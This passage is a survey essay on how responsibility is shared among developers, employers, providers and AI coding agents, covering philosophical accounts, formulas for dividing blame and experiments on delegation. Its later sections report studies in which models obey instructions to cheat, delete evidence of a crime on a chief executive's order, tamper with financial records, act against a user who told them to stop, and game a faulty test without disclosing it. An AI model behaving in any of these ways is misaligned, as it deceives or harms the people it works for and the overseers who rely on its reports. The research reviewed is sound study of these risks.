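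Levy (2018) adds in *Socializing Responsibility* that an institution can be responsible for what its members fail to know. People judge which sources to trust partly by signals that institutions provide, so someone can form a false belief without being careless. If the employer had told its staff that the agent could reach only test data, the employer would be partly responsible for the developer's ignorance.

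This is a better answer to the problem of many hands than Hanson's. The company is responsible because it could have judged the risk and acted differently. Its office furniture could do neither, so it isn't responsible, even if it was necessary to the meeting.

### From companies to AI systems

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) compares AI systems to companies. Both pursue goals and affect society without being human. List tentatively argues that AI systems, like companies, could under certain conditions qualify as responsible moral agents and hold limited rights.

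The comparison with companies challenges Himma's claim that it makes no sense to censure something that can't feel shame, because a company feels nothing either. Anyone who requires consciousness for blame must apparently treat blaming a company as a figure of speech, or as blaming the people in it.

As with Chai and Railton's comparison, the analogy between companies and AI systems is limited because only companies contain people. Pettit's group agents can judge right and wrong because their members can, whereas an AI system would need that ability itself. List's argument shows that being nonhuman does not rule out responsibility, but it does not show that a present-day coding agent qualifies.

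List also proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral or somebody has agreed in advance to take on the liability. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, thinks the demand for moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking quality. He also argues that the liability agreements would work only by applying independently justified rules for group responsibility, so AI would need no special rules.

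### A developer with several agents

AI systems might also belong to group agents instead of resembling them. In a talk at the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), David Storrs-Fox asked whether a mixed group of humans and AI could be blameworthy. For a software team, the answer depends on whether the team is an agent and whether the machines count as members.

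Suppose a developer runs four coding agents, one that writes changes and three that review them. A script accepts a change if at least two reviewers mark it correct and at least two mark it safe. One reviewer might mark a change correct but unsafe, another safe but incorrect, and the third both correct and safe. The script would then accept a change that two of the three reviewers would reject, which is the same pattern as in the court.

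So the voting pattern alone can't make something a group agent. If it could, a few lines of code would be enough. In Pettit's account, the members notice when the group's views conflict and work to make them consistent, because others will hold the group to what it has decided. Critics object that this assumes there is already a group whose members care whether it has a single view. The objection is a problem for Pettit, but it helps explain what the four agents lack. The script doesn't detect conflicts between today's decision and yesterday's, and nobody will hold "the reviewers" to either.

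The developer could supply what is missing by reading the results, correcting bad decisions and changing the rules. The arrangement could then meet all three of Pettit's conditions, but only because the developer meets them. It would be simpler to say that a responsible person is using complicated tools. If the developer stops paying attention, the arrangement loses its ability to judge right from wrong just when that ability is needed.

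The invented deletion has even less structure. One person and one agent worked on a single task, with no shared procedure for decisions about the live database. The deletion looks like the result of a chain of causes that included a person who could have stopped it. The employer is a much better candidate for a group agent because it lasts from one project to the next, can take in evidence about stray passwords, and can change its rules on access.

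A lasting team of several people and software agents, by contrast, might qualify as a group agent if its rules also bound the developer and if it recorded its decisions and revised them in response to criticism. Even then, the software agents might be part of the team's equipment rather than members, much as a court's filing system helps it reach decisions without being a judge.

### Co-agency and the powerful

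Recent work often uses the term "co-agency" for what people and AI systems do together. Kropp and Renner (2026) illustrate it in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* with a boy they call Noah, who began washing his hands compulsively during the COVID-19 pandemic. The case combines observations from research on sensors in psychotherapy. Noah's therapists offer him a wristband that measures his heart rate and skin conductance and alerts him when his stress rises, so that he can use what he learned in therapy. The therapists rely on Noah's parents, the technicians, and the wristband's data processing, which they barely understand.

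Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility arises from the relations among all these parties and nobody can attribute it to separate actors. But they also describe whoever must answer for the consequences as accountable. It is hard to see how Noah's parents could demand an answer from a set of relations. They would have to ask a therapist, a clinic or a manufacturer.

More practically, they observe that badly coordinated networks fragment responsibility because the participants know too little about one another. That fits the deletion well, since whoever stored the live password may not have known that agents search project files.

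Still, a powerful company could find this way of talking convenient. After the deletion, the provider might tell customers that the loss had emerged from a complex network of people, tools and settings. That would be true, and it would make the provider's choices look like one small item in a long list. Yet a provider can change how the agent behaves for every user at once, while a developer may be unable to change even the default settings at work. Kropp and Renner note only in a footnote that a few large corporations dominate data and digital infrastructure, and their general claim about relations gives no extra weight to whoever has the most control.

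Holding individuals responsible can also protect the powerful. If everyone focuses on the developer who clicked "approve", few people will ask why the provider's request was so easy to approve without reading. Levy worries that the focus on individual responsibility has distracted people from reforming institutions. Latour makes a related point about a speed bump, whose engineers are no longer there but still affect every driver who passes. He doesn't treat a maker's absence as an excuse, and he reads *Frankenstein* as the story of a man whose crime was abandoning his creature.

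Describing the network of people and machines can help to find the people behind a default setting, provided the description includes what each of them should have done. *Behind the Paper*, which introduces the 2026 article *From Assistants to Agents*, suggests examining how much initiative the AI system has, how far its decisions extend, who oversees it and who is responsible for the results. It warns that accountability can erode when these roles blur, even if people are still involved.

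In the deletion case, the agent had enough initiative to use a password nobody had mentioned, and its decisions extended to any database the password opened. The only oversight was one unread request. If the employer had written down these arrangements beforehand, somebody might have noticed that the request was the only safeguard for the customers' records. People might still be tempted to avoid responsibility because many others were involved. Luciano Floridi would address this with a default rule that holds everyone who contributed to the result fully responsible for it, unless they can show otherwise.

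## Ways to calculate each party's share

*Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) assigns full responsibility to everyone involved, so it doesn't need to divide it. Other researchers have tried to calculate each party's share. One formula counts the other things that would have had to change before that party made the difference, and another measures how far the machine's output determines the result. A developer who approves every command without reading it can be assigned 100%, 50% or none of the responsibility for the same deletion, depending on the formula and the details of the case.

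### Full responsibility by default

Floridi's rule is meant for good or bad results that come from individually morally neutral acts. *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (Floridi, 2012) gives the example of a British bank's charity credit cards. For every £100 a customer spent, the bank gave 25p to a charity, and between 1994 and 2007 the cards linked to Oxfam raised £3 million. No single purchase was a notable act of generosity. Harm can build up in the same way, and nobody is then responsible under a theory that bases responsibility on bad intentions.

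His procedure has five steps:

1. Identify the result that the group's actions produced together.
2. Identify the network of people and machines that caused it.
3. Make every member of the network equally and fully responsible, at least to begin with.
4. Correct the result.
5. Repeat the process until the result is acceptable.

Floridi models this on the training of neural networks. A neural network passes an input forward through layers of connected units to produce an output. If the output is wrong, the training program works backward from the error and adjusts the connections. In his comparison, past events are the input, the members of society are the units, and the harm is the output. Laws, codes of conduct and incentives adjust the connections between members.

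The comparison suits the last two steps better than the third. Training corrects each connection according to how much a small change to it would reduce the error, so it may leave some almost unchanged. A method that copied training more closely would put the most pressure on whoever could most easily have prevented the harm.

Members of the network can reduce or escape their responsibility by showing that they had no part in the interactions that led to the harm. Floridi uses two Dutch Supreme Court rulings to illustrate how this might work. Dutch traffic rules let two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the court held all three cyclists in such a group entirely responsible, including the two who had been riding legally before the third joined them, because any of them could easily have corrected the situation. In a 1931 case, a fourth boat had moored alongside three others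 on a river where the limit was three. The court held only those in charge of the fourth boat responsible, because the others would have found it much harder to correct the situation.

The boats don't quite fit the clause, because the first three contributed to the result. The court excused them because they had little control over it. Floridi later allows for this, suggesting that responsibility could vary with each party's ability to avoid the outcome. In the deletion case, the developer, the employer and the provider look like the cyclists, because each could have prevented the loss fairly easily. The customers look like the first three boats, because they contributed to the loss by supplying the records but could not protect them.

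The rule matters most in the version of the case where everyone took reasonable precautions. Matthias would find nobody responsible for the loss, while Floridi would start by holding everyone fully responsible.

Floridi accepts that this is sometimes unfair to people who meant no harm and were not careless. Some harms are tragic, he says, and people find themselves responsible for things they could not have avoided. In other cases, he thinks advance notice makes up for part of the unfairness. If everyone knows the rule, and knows that everyone else knows it, they can restrain themselves and each other. The rule then serves mainly to prevent harm and only secondarily to punish.

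Notifying people helps only if they can act on it. In a footnote, Floridi grants that a successful executive can challenge a boss's bad policy more easily than a young employee can. A junior developer who knows that the project files contain a live password may be unable to get anyone to remove it.

The rule could also make people too cautious. Some cyclists might never ride in pairs, in case a third joined them, while reckless ones relied on everybody else's care. People might even avoid useful joint projects. Floridi replies that reckless people would still be responsible for their own recklessness, and that incentives and social pressure could correct the balance. Something like insurance could encourage reasonable risks. These additions are sensible, but they require someone to work out who took which risk, a task the default rule was supposed to make less important.

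Floridi's rule is most useful for deciding who should help prevent another deletion, but it is a poor guide to how much each party contributed to the one that happened.

### Counting what else would have had to change

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern measure how close an outcome came to depending on one event. They score the event 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on it. An event that was not a cause scores zero.

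They explain the idea with an election among 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, no single voter could have changed the result. But if five of them had voted for the opponent, the count would have been 6–5, and any of the winner's remaining supporters could have reversed it by switching. Five votes have to change before one voter's choice is decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), or 1/6. If the real vote was 6–5, k is 0 and each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

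Those six degrees add up to 6, so they are not shares of a fixed total. The same is true in the deletion case. The developer's approval has a degree of 1 because refusing the command would have saved the records. The agent's command and the stored password also have a degree of 1 each, because the deletion required both.

Suppose that two agents each proposed a deletion command, the developer approved both separately, and the commands reached the database at the same moment. Either command alone would have caused the deletion. Stopping one makes no difference unless the other fails too, so k is 1 and each command has a degree of 1/2. Each approval also has a degree of 1/2, half what it would be with only one agent. But if both agents used the same stored password, removing it would have stopped them both, so the password still has a degree of 1.

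The formula scores events, not people. The developer could have saved the records by refusing both commands, yet neither approval scores more than 1/2.

The order of events also affects each party's share. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's throw scores zero because it never hit the bottle. Suzy's scores 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the analyst may consider a case in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy misses despite his perfect aim. Two analysts could therefore agree on everything that happened and still give different figures for the first of two deletion commands.

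Courts do not necessarily follow such figures. If both rocks hit the bottle at the same time and Billy has no money, American law may let its owner recover the full $100 price from Suzy, even though her degree is only 1/2.

The formula also ignores the size of a contribution. Chockler and Halpern describe a porch that can hold 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They say each person has a degree of 1/2, but by their own definition it should be 1, because removing either load would have saved the porch. They suggest weighting the causes by size, which doesn't help here for the same reason. If the porch could hold only 50 pounds, either load would be enough to break it, and the weighted formula would give 0.9 to the larger load and 0.1 to the smaller.

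People who want shares that add up to 1 could use the Shapley value, which Chockler and Halpern mention as a possible refinement. This method from game theory averages what each participant adds over all the orders in which they could join. With three necessary causes, each gets 1/3. But if the analyst lists the open route to the live database as a fourth cause, every share falls to 1/4, although the developer did the same thing. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a different refinement, which takes account of what is normal. It could help explain why people would name a misplaced password as the cause sooner than a routine request.

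Engineers can use the original formula before anything goes wrong. Chockler and Halpern point out that a component with a degree of responsibility of 1 is critical, so a fault-tolerant system should have no such components. If only a developer's refusal keeps the records safe, that refusal has a degree of 1 for their survival. If the password also doesn't allow deletion, each safeguard has a degree of 1/2, and the records can survive the failure of either one.

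### How much the person adds to the machine's answer

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) object that the 1/(k+1) rule applies only to a known set of actions with a known outcome, but a system's designer needs to know how much a person will contribute on average over many future cases. Their measure uses entropy, information theory's measure of uncertainty, expressed in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain result has an entropy of 0.

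Let Z be the outcome and Y the machine's part in producing it. The person's share of responsibility is

H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's part is known. Douer and Meyer attribute whatever remains to the person.

Suppose a machine recommends "run" and "stop" equally often, and a person reverses its recommendation at random 2% of the time. The outcome is still "run" half the time, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, there is a 98% chance that the outcome matches it and a 2% chance that it doesn't. The remaining uncertainty is

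−0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14 bits

and the person's share is about 14%. That is seven times the rate of reversals, because entropy rises steeply when a nearly certain result becomes slightly less certain. Other rates of random reversal give these shares:

| How often the person reverses the machine | Person's share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 2% of the time | 14% |
| 10% of the time | 47% |
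| Half the time | 100% |
| Always | 0% |

Under the definition, a person's share of responsibility is 100% exactly when the outcome is independent of the machine. Someone who decides by tossing a coin therefore has full responsibility. Someone who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends has none, because the recommendation still determines the outcome.

In their own calculations, Douer and Meyer assume a rational person who has separate information and uses it well. Such a person departs from the machine's advice for good reasons, unlike someone who decides by tossing a coin. The general formula does not require this assumption, and it cannot distinguish good judgement from random choice.

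This calculation gives even odder results for approval requests. A careful developer might read every command, refuse those that name the live database and approve the rest. If the command's wording counts as part of the machine's output, the wording determines whether the command runs, so this developer's share is zero. If the analyst records only that the agent asked to run something, the agent's part never varies and can't help predict the outcome. A developer who refuses one command in a hundred at random then has a share of 100%.

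The measure works better for the systems Douer and Meyer had in mind. Their main example is a weapon that classifies objects as targets and leaves the final decision to a person. The person and the machine observe different properties of each object. In the calculations, if the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person at telling targets from other objects, the person's share drops below 20%, even though the person can always overrule it. The share is the same whether the person must authorise each attack or only has the chance to stop it, because the model ignores the time a decision takes, which would matter to a developer trying to interrupt a fast deletion.

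Douer and Meyer conclude that simply putting a person in the loop can be misleading, because the person may have a duty to control the machine but little actual influence over it. They also warn that calling such a person responsible may expose them to undeserved legal liability. This warning is fair when oversight is badly designed, but a developer can also reduce their own share to zero by approving everything, and that is no reason to excuse them.

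### Testing the measure on students

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played factory inspectors. They saw rectangles of varying length and had to accept the "intact" items, which were usually shorter, and reject the "defective" ones. A red or green light showed how a classification system had classified each item. Students lost two points for accepting a defective item and one point for rejecting an intact one, and they earned one point for a correct decision.

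Half the students had an easier task, because the two sets of lengths overlapped less. Each student worked through 100 items with a system that was right 87% of the time and 100 with one that was right 69% of the time. The first 50 of each 100 were mainly for practice. Douer and Meyer calculated the share that an ideal decision-maker would have and compared it with the share calculated from the students' actual choices.

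| Student's task | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Harder | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Easier | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Easier | More accurate | 47% | 60% |

As predicted, the students relied more on the better system. The largest error came from those who had the harder task and the more accurate system. They trusted their own judgement too much and would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. Their share of responsibility was nearly four times the prediction because they made worse decisions.

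The students also rated how much they had contributed, and their ratings followed much the same pattern as the measured shares. But how good they thought the system was explained more of the variation in these ratings than the measured shares did. People may therefore judge their own contribution mainly by how good the machine seems.

A second experiment, with 30 students, tested what happens when a system's priorities differ from its user's. All of the students did the harder task, and both systems were equally good at telling the items apart. One was tuned so strongly toward catching defects that it also flagged 65% of the intact items. The model predicted that the person's share would be 12% with the ordinary system and 73% with this one, because a sensible user would discount its frequent warnings. Across the two experiments, the predictions correlated strongly with both the measured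 shares and the students' ratings.

These were short, repetitive tasks with immediate feedback, whereas a developer rarely learns within two seconds whether approving a command was a mistake. The measure also requires the pattern of behaviour to stay stable, and a coding agent's behaviour can change whenever its provider updates the model.

### A theorem about responsibility that nobody can hold

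Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that some combinations of people and AI agents make a fair division impossible. They require a division to meet four conditions:

- Attributability: a party gets a share only if it had a causal effect on that type of outcome.
- Foreseeability: a party's share cannot exceed the probability that it could have given to the outcome, knowing what it knew and what it was about to do.
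- Non-vacuity: at least one party's share is more than trivial.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies when people and AI agents influence each other in a loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga score each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's, both measured from 0 to 1. No division of responsibility can meet all four conditions if the least autonomous AI agent in any such loop scores above 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of parties in the smallest loop.

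Take a loop of one developer and one coding agent, for which the threshold is 0.5. Suppose the agent scores 0.8 and 0.9, so that its autonomy is 0.72. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so by attributability nobody else can have a share.
2. Neither member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − 0.72, or 0.28.
3. By foreseeability, neither share can exceed 0.28, so together they come to at most 0.56.
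4. Completeness requires a total of 1, so at least 44% of the responsibility has nowhere to go.

Better logs or an oversight board would not help unless they also made the agent less autonomous. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the result on 3,000 randomly generated groups, which confirms only that their calculations are consistent with the theorem. They did not measure the autonomy of any real system. In their invented examples, a hospital system scores 0.175 and a group of trading programs scores 0.621, both below the threshold of 0.667 for a loop of three.

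Much depends on the conditions, as the effect of changing them shows:

| Change | Effect on the conflict |
|---|---|
| People review the AI's work, but it does not respond to them | Disappears, because there is no loop |
| Shares need only add up to 0.9 | Remains, with the threshold for a loop of two rising from 0.5 to 0.55 |
| No party needs more than a trivial share | Remains, because the proof does not use this condition |
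| The group's combined foresight replaces each member's | Remains, at a higher threshold |
| Only the group as a whole must have caused the outcome | Disappears |
| Foreseeability no longer limits a share | Disappears, because the members can simply split the total |

The theorem also makes three technical assumptions. The first is that an AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of following human wishes and acting on private information, though a small departure from this would shift the threshold only slightly. The second is that the loop settles into one stable pattern. The third is that a party can foresee an outcome if and only if it can affect it, which would not be true of a program that only monitors.

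Two steps of the proof are weaker than they look. The first assumes that nobody outside the loop affects the outcome. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that such outcomes always exist, because a change made outside the loop leaves the rules inside it unchanged. But such a change can still affect what goes into the loop. For example, an employer who leaves a live password in the project files affects what the developer and the agent do together, and can therefore have a share.

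The second step has the same weakness as Matthias's claim that nobody can predict a learning machine. Anyone who knows that an opaque agent deletes something important in nine out of ten sessions can foresee a deletion with 90% confidence, so the supposed limit of 0.28 does not apply to them.

The foreseeability condition also gives strange results when no AI is involved. A lone driver who carelessly takes a 1% risk of a crash, and then crashes, could have at most 1% of the responsibility, leaving the other 99% with nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result below their threshold only by assuming that the parties' foresight adds up to at least 1. Under ordinary negligence, by contrast, a small chance of serious harm can be enough to make a person fully to blame.

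Completeness treats responsibility as a fixed quantity, but neither Floridi nor Chockler and Halpern do. So the theorem is best taken as a warning to anyone who wants percentages that add up to 100 and are each capped by what that party could foresee. It does not show that customers who lose their records will have nobody to hold responsible.

### From a causal share to blame

Three developers might each approve the same deletion command for different reasons. One reads it carefully, but a display fault shows the name of the test database. Another clicks without reading. The third knows exactly what the command will do and wants to hurt the company. In each case a refusal would have saved the records, so all three approvals have a degree of responsibility of 1, even though the developers don't deserve the same blame.

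Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their degree of responsibility leaves out a person's intentions and the alternatives they had, both of which matter morally. To account for what the person knew, they define a separate "degree of blame", which averages the person's degree of responsibility over the situations they thought possible.

One example is a firing squad of ten in which one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have zero. But if each marksman thinks every rifle is equally likely to have the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

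A developer who thought there was a 2% chance that the command would reach live data would have a degree of blame of 0.02. One who never considered the possibility would have a degree of zero, which seems too generous. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who didn't know that a drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and whose patient died from it. A lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have checked. The doctor's degree of blame is high if it is calculated from what the doctor should have known. The same adjustment would raise the figure for a developer who approved a command that plainly named the live database.

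The figure can also change when people learn more afterwards. In another of their examples, a farmer's insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs $300. Before anyone falls ill, the expected cost of the spraying is $30. Once the neighbour has a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that the spraying caused it, which suggests damages of $100. That might be a reasonable way to set compensation, but it doesn't depend on whether the spraying was wrong.

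The degree of blame has the same limitation. A developer might accept a 2% risk to the records to stop an attack on the system or to leave work five minutes early, and the number would be 0.02 in both cases. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) gets closer to the moral question by measuring an action's blameworthiness relative to an alternative action and accounting for what each party could know. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adapts the information measure to past events and includes a figure for how reasonable the person's action was in a single case.

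Someone still has to choose what to compare the person's conduct with and decide what the person should have known. A developer who approves a command without reading it looks worse when compared with one who reads every command than with a typical developer facing the fortieth request of the day.

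## How delegation to machines changes conduct and blame

Experiments can show how people behave when they hand a task to a machine, whether the result feels like their own doing, and whom observers blame when it goes wrong. Somebody still has to decide what a reasonable person would have done, because experiments can't settle that.

### Cheating through a machine

Psychologists often measure dishonesty with a die. Participants see a roll, report the number and earn more for higher numbers, so they can gain by lying. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave 597 Americans the same series of ten rolls and paid them one cent per point reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

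One group reported the rolls themselves. The other groups had a simple program report them, and each group gave it instructions in a different way.

| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Entered each number | 95% |
| Rules | Stated what the program should report for each face of the die | About 75% |
| Training examples | Picked one of three sets of sample reports: accurate, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
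| A goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, with 801 people, one group again reported the rolls themselves, while everyone else could choose whether to delegate. About half of those with a choice delegated, whichever method was available, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the table.

Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. Someone who writes a rule has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the program to report every two as a six, but someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to. A developer who tells a coding agent to get the tests passing by five o'clock, without asking how, may be in a similar position to the person turning the dial.

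The 15% figure for the dial may understate how many people meant to be honest. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. Relabelling the dial did not change the result, but a middle setting may reflect indecision as much as a wish to cheat.

### How often machines and people obey

Next, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, one set for a human and one for a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. Another 975 people and GPT-4 then carried out the instructions. The human agents could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted.

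Humans and machines both nearly always followed honest instructions, but machines more often obeyed instructions to report the highest possible score regardless of the die rolls. Köbis and colleagues found the same difference in a tax task, where participants reported their earnings and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, while machines obeyed about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

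In the tax version, people did ask for slightly more dishonesty from machines than from human agents, intending machines to declare 83% of the income and humans 85%. That gap is small compared with the difference in how readily machines and humans obeyed. A dishonest employer who must rely on a human subordinate risks a refusal, and a machine that nearly always complies removes that check.

Warning the models in general terms that dishonesty violates "principles of fairness and integrity" made GPT-4 mostly honest in the die task. The other three models mostly kept cheating in that task unless the user's own message ended with an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, and few people who want a machine to cheat will add that line.

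### Newer models

The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and the comparison of all four in the die task dates from January 2025. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of either task on newer models. In other experiments, newer models were given dishonest orders, and the results varied widely between models.

Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, assigned each of 16 models to monitor messages at a fictional bank and told it to protect the bank's profits and obey its chief executive. In the scenario, an employee who has found evidence of fraud goes to meet the chief executive, then writes to a colleague that he is bleeding in the basement. The chief executive orders the model to delete the employee's messages. Each model ran the scenario ten times, and the model deleted the messages in 105 of the 160 runs. Four models never deleted them, and one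 of those, GPT-5.2, tried to get help for the employee in all ten of its runs.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also refused all ten times, although it had obeyed 98% of the instructions to cheat fully at dice. So a model's obedience when only a few cents are at stake is a poor guide to whether it will obey an order to hide a violent crime.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used a subtler request, in which the founder of a failed start-up asks an agent to tidy a file that lists a $35,000 payment to himself and claims that the line is out of date. Over 20 runs per model, DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records every time, GPT-5.5 did so 13 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models on these figures because they refined the scenario against particular models. Two of the five researchers work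 for Anthropic, whose models each tampered in zero to eight of 20 runs.

Besides obeying or refusing, an agent can act against its user. In one run GPT-5.5 first sent investors a misleading notice for the founder, then contacted the lawyer handling the closure and warned the investors, even though the founder had told it to stop. Lynch and colleagues consider this intervention a failure too, because the agent could be wrong about its user's guilt. They think it should have refused to help further.

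A coding agent may cheat even when the developer wants honest work. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports on coding tasks that no agent could complete honestly, because a faulty test contradicted the task. Nobody asked the models to cheat, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 103 of 120 attempts and clearly explained the conflict in only 19 of those. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and almost always reported the faulty test.

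These results make vague goals harder to judge. Two developers could give an agent identical instructions, asking only for passing tests, and one might not know that the agent cheated while the other suspected it and preferred not to ask.

### Feeling in control and judging oneself the cause

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. In *Sense of Agency*, Haggard (2026) distinguishes this experience from the facts about who did what. A person can cause something without feeling that they did. Psychologists try to detect the feeling without asking about it, and one sign they use is intentional binding: when people deliberately cause an event, they tend to perceive the action and its effect as closer together in time than they were.

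*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) studies people who give a computer an order. The preprint is dated October 2026, but Didion and colleagues probably collected the data for its first experiment between 2020 and 2022, before coding agents were in common use. They don't give a date for the experiment, but they ran it online because COVID-19 restrictions kept participants out of the laboratory, and they analysed the data with a July 2022 version of RStudio.

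In that experiment, 36 people pressed a key, which produced a beep. A synthetic voice then named a direction, and a square moved that way. Participants estimated the time between one event and the next. They showed binding between their key press and the beep, but not between the voice and the movement.

In the second experiment, 50 people played a simple game. They pressed a key, the voice said "left" or "right", and a ghost moved, winning or losing ten points. In some rounds the players chose the direction with an arrow key, and in others they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. Either way, they showed binding between the key press and the voice but not between the voice and the ghost's movement.

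When asked directly, however, players mostly said they had caused the movement if they had picked the direction and won points. After rounds in which they pressed the space bar, they mostly said they had not caused it, whether they won or lost.

The experiments show less binding for the final outcome than for the computer's first response, but they don't clearly show that the final outcome had none. This is because Didion and colleagues corrected the estimates of each interval's length using a method that normally makes the errors average about zero over all trials, so if one interval seems too short, another has to seem too long. They do report a similar pattern in the uncorrected estimates from the first experiment.

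Le et al. (2026) found that the two kinds of measure can also diverge in the opposite direction. In two online experiments, people who believed that an artificial partner might act in a shared task reported less control but showed more binding. These results don't strictly contradict Didion's, because the partner could step in, whereas Didion's computer only responded to a key press. But together, the results make it risky to treat binding as a direct measure of how responsible someone feels.

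Approving an agent's command is more like pressing the space bar than choosing an arrow, because the agent has already chosen the details. If the finding carries over, a developer who clicks "yes" may sincerely feel that the deletion was the agent's doing. Players almost never chose to lose points, and Didion and colleagues excluded the few cases where they did, so the game can't show how people judge themselves when their own specific choice turns out badly.

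Didion and colleagues suggest adding friction so that people stop to consider their responsibility before they give an instruction. Developers who already approve commands without close review would need friction that they won't click through as well.

### Whom observers blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States to judge a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. Participants rated how much each party caused the losses and how much blame it deserved. Each rating used a separate scale from 0 to 100, so the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

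In one study, about 160 people read one of three versions. These are the average ratings:

| Version | User as cause | AI as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for money and says to get it by hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the aim and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

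Whoever chose the crime got most of the blame. Whether the AI had also chosen the aim made little difference, although choosing it gave the AI far more independence. Users in the second version still received 50 points of blame for a request that was innocent in itself.

Another study swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a person for money and the person chose to hack. Participants gave the person 94 points of blame, 20 more than the AI had received for the same choice. When the instruction specified hacking, participants blamed the person more than the AI, whether the person gave the instruction or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer than an AI to refuse an order.

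They then added the provider, which they call the developer. In the version where the user ordered the hacking, the provider had learned from its tests that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the provider had skipped the tests. Participants saw the provider as a major cause in both versions, even though it was far removed from the theft. Compared with the earlier study, ratings of the user fell, especially where the AI had chosen the crime, while ratings of the AI hardly changed.

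Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human party affects only how people judge the other humans. This goes further than the evidence, because the provider was at fault in both versions, and a provider that had tested its system properly might not have reduced the blame on the user. The comparison also uses groups recruited for separate studies rather than people randomly assigned to read about a provider or not.

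Their last study is also evidence against a special rule for humans. The AI now consisted of a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. Where the AI chose hacking, blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although the story included no other person. Any additional party, human or not, may draw attention away from the user.

### The nearest human

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, but this protects the technology at the operator's expense.

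One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed the operators only that the system had sent the signal to close it. A developer has much the same problem when the screen shows the name of the test database but the command goes to the live one.

In the hacking studies, users who had set only an innocent goal received less blame than the AI. This doesn't support the simple version of the idea, in which blame always falls on the nearest person. But these users were not supervising the AI the way Elish's operators supervise a machine, with nominal power to step in.

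In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues gave participants descriptions of crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a person and a machine shared control. One was driving and the other could override. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the person more.

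That pattern fits the moral crumple zone better, although a driver who makes a mistake deserves some blame. It also fits the original deletion, where the agent proposed the wrong command and the developer failed to stop it. Observers might blame that developer more than the user who only asked for money, but none of the hacking stories included a request for approval. Carro and Lagnado also cite studies of automated vehicles in which people blamed the human less than the system, and describe the evidence as mixed.

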